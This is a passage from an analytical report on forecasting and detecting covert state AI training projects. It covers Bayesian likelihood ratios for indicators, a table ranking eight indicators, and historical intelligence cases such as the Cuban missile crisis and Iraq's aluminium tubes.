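The more companies an analyst watches, the more innocent look-alikes weaken the evidence. Suppose a covert project has a 50% chance of placing an anomalous order in a given year and an ordinary company has a 2% chance. If the analyst watches six companies, the chance of seeing at least one such order is about 11% without a covert project and 56% with one, roughly the five-to-one ratio in the example. If she watches 30 companies, the ratio falls to 1.6, and seeing an order should raise her forecast only from 9% to 14%. With 100 companies, the ratio is under 1.1, because she would almost certainly see an odd order anyway. She would then learn far more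 from investigating who placed the order than from seeing it.

This matters most for small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. That is at least several times the number above 10 megawatts, and it excludes other buildings that use as much power.

The ratio also depends on what "no covert project" means. In Zlotnick's example, a large country has been threatening a small neighbour for weeks when its troops start moving towards the border. The analyst already believes that the large country wants to apply extreme pressure, and troop movements are almost as likely under that plan as under an invasion. They therefore barely change his estimate, even though they look decisive afterwards. Similarly, if an analyst already knows that a state's companies are rushing to build commercial data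 centres and hiding their plans from competitors, another secret purchase should barely change the forecast. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, the analyst has to compare the covert explanation with the best innocent one, because comparing it with a vague assumption that nothing is going on makes the purchase look like stronger evidence than it is.

Somebody may also have planted the evidence. In the earlier case with few innocent buyers, an order had a 50% chance of appearing with a project and 10% without. If there is also a 20% chance that someone fakes such an order, whether or not a project exists, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 2.1, and the analyst should move from 9 to 18%. If instead only a state without a project would fake an order, to look stronger than it is, and would do so 40% of the time, she should barely change her forecast. A decoy meant to draw attention away from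 a real site would be evidence that a project exists, but it would mislead her about where it is.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will matter more as AI spreads disinformation and noise. But human sources can lie too, and analysts are poor at judging their reliability neutrally. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst in 1962 might have doubted Cuban refugees who described missiles near Havana mainly because he doubted that the Soviets would do something so foolish. It is safer for analysts to record how reliable a source is before learning what the source reported.

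An analyst who treats a ceiling as certain can't be moved by any evidence that the true number is higher. Epoch AI's interval for chips smuggled to China through 2025 ends at 1.6 million H100e, which leaves about a 5% chance of a higher number. If investigators found something 20 times likelier when the true number is above 1.6 million than when it isn't, that 5% would rise to 51%. An analyst who started at 0.1% would reach only 2%, though a second, independent finding of the same strength would take her to 29%. If she had treated 1.6 million as a fixed maximum, she would stay at zero after any number of findings and would have to explain each of them away, as American analysts did with the calcium from Bitterfeld.

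Government announcements need different treatment because they can cause a project as well as reveal one. In 1962, President Kennedy warned that he would take a grave view of Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst reasoning mechanically might have raised the odds that missiles were coming, because such a warning was more likely if they were, even though Kennedy meant to prevent the shipment. For cases like this, Zlotnick recommends imagining even odds and estimating directly what they would be after the announcement. For example, new American limits on renting chips abroad might make a covert project harder or persuade a government that it needs one.

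### Ranking the indicators

An ideal indicator would give years of warning, appear only when there is a covert project, and be impossible to fake. The table ranks eight indicators by lead time, which is how long before the end of a 100-day training run they could appear. Discrimination is how well an indicator distinguishes a covert project from innocent activity. Ratings are marked D if they rest on data and J if they rest on judgement.

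| Indicator | Lead time | Discrimination | Ease of faking | Moves the date earlier | Moves the date later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of a large site | 1.3 to 3.9 years (D) | Low (J) | Hard (J) | Work finishes ahead of schedule | Foundations or steel are late |
| Specialists leaving for a closed employer | Perhaps years (J) | Low (J) | Moderate (J) | An experienced team moves together | Its members return to open work |
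| Smuggled or missing chips | Months to years (J) | Low (D, few cases) | Moderate (J) | One buyer turns out to hold tens of thousands | The chips turn up at ordinary companies |
| Orders for transformers and chillers | Months or more (J) | Low to medium (J) | Easy (J) | Suppliers deliver early | The buyer cancels or waits in a backlog |
| Steady electrical load or heat | About 100 days (D) | Low (J) | Hard (J) | The load starts sooner than expected | The load stops or stays small |
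| Training pattern on a meter at a declared site | Just under 100 days (D) | High (D, one study) | Costly (D) | The pattern appears | Readings stay clean |
| Insider's report | Any time (J) | High with proven access (J) | Easy without documents (J) | The source says a run has begun | The source describes failed runs |
| Unexplained AI capability | None (J) | Low (J) | Moderate (J) | An attack needs a model better than any known one | Investigators trace it to a known model |

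Most of the marks are J, and even some of the D ratings, such as those for construction times, are borrowed from commercial projects. The 100 days for electrical load come from the assumed length of the run, so a project that trained for nine months would give more warning. The meter's high rating rests on how often it caught hidden training. The best disguise needed 93% more computing power for the same result, so evading the meter would stretch a 100-day run to 193 days on the same chips.

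The earliest indicators are poor at distinguishing a covert training run from other activity. A government that waits for an indicator with a high likelihood ratio may have about three months left before the run ends, unless an insider comes forward. To act earlier, it has to combine several weak signs from different sources. Construction is visible from outside and hard to fake, and an insider's report can explain what the building is for, so the two complement each other fairly well.

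Scher ranks ways to find covert projects similarly, with whistleblowers first and sting operations last, but he describes the order as an informal assessment of costs and benefits. He also expects secret AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint.

A treaty would add a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors as another indicator. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation in that case, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. A refusal would be fairly strong evidence of a violation, though a state might refuse because it feared that inspectors would steal commercial or military secrets.

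### Forecasting habits and the evidence for them

Forecasters and warning specialists commonly recommend giving ranges instead of single dates, writing down assumptions, choosing signposts in advance, appointing a rival team and reviewing the forecast on a schedule. The evidence for most of these practices is indirect.

A range is useful only if it is wide enough and in the right place. American analysts' 1946 range for the first Soviet bomb started too late, although it was closer than the single date that replaced it. The closest experimental evidence comes from brief training that improved national security officials' judgements, but the officials were estimating probabilities, not ranges of dates. The range also has to cover more than disagreement among colleagues. Readers liked that Schweitzer's reports plotted the spread of analysts' estimates, but analysts who share a false assumption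 can produce a very narrow spread.

Written assumptions have a mixed record. In June 1947 American analysts wrote the calcium and uranium figures next to each other and kept the wrong one. Sixty years later, the draft estimate on Iran repeated the old judgement despite stricter procedures, until new intelligence arrived. Writing down an assumption probably helps more if the analyst also writes what would make her abandon it. For a chip forecast, she might write that her ceiling assumes smugglers moved less than 1.6 million H100e, and that she will recalculate the ceiling if seizures exceed a stated number.

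Signposts extend this to the whole forecast. The experts who reviewed the Soviet missile programme in 1959 could learn from a low number of test flights because they had stated beforehand how many to expect. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner described a first experiment in measuring how relevant patterns of indicators were to different kinds of hostile action. It would be difficult to do the same for covert AI training because no one has a set of known covert runs to compare the patterns with. The Institute for Progress nevertheless recommends that US agencies produce this kind of warning analysis on Chinese AI. An analyst can at least decide in advance how finding nothing will affect her estimate. For example, she could decide to lower it only if searchers have found half of the test sites that year.

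The Energy and State departments were right to dissent about Iraq's aluminum tubes, but the Air Force's dissenting estimate of Soviet missiles in 1960 was the least accurate of all. These cases show that a dissent can be worth reading, but they don't show that a rival team makes the final forecast more accurate. The forecasting tournament that found a benefit from teams doesn't show this either, because it tested people working together.

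Schweitzer's project got some of the advantages of a rival team without appointing one. Each analyst submitted evidence, a coordinator circulated the full list without names, and everyone scored it alone. The project kept individual scores anonymous because some analysts had shown a slight tendency to manipulate the result when they disliked where it was heading. To support using expert opinion, Schweitzer cites a 1937 study in which 220 people estimated the chance of war within ten years between 88 pairs of countries. Their estimates correlated highly with who fought whom in the Second World War and the order in which countries joined. This suggests that people can rank risks well, but a correlation doesn't show that their probabilities were right.

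Scheduled review has better support than the other habits. Miller's study suggests that American nuclear forecasts improved around 1960 because the agencies learned from reviewing their past estimates. The agencies could compare those estimates with what had happened, but reviewers of a covert-AI forecast may have no outcome to compare it with. Schweitzer's group also reported on a fixed schedule and its readers were pleased, but he concedes that this may have been more because its charts were brief and clear than because its method was valid.

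It is hard to test whether formal updating improves warnings. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk compared it with conventional analysis on the question, posed in August 1969, of whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear facilities within a month. The attack never came, and a single question can't show which method is more accurate. As Zlotnick explains, a forecast of no change is usually right, so researchers would need a great many trials to collect enough surprises for a fair comparison.
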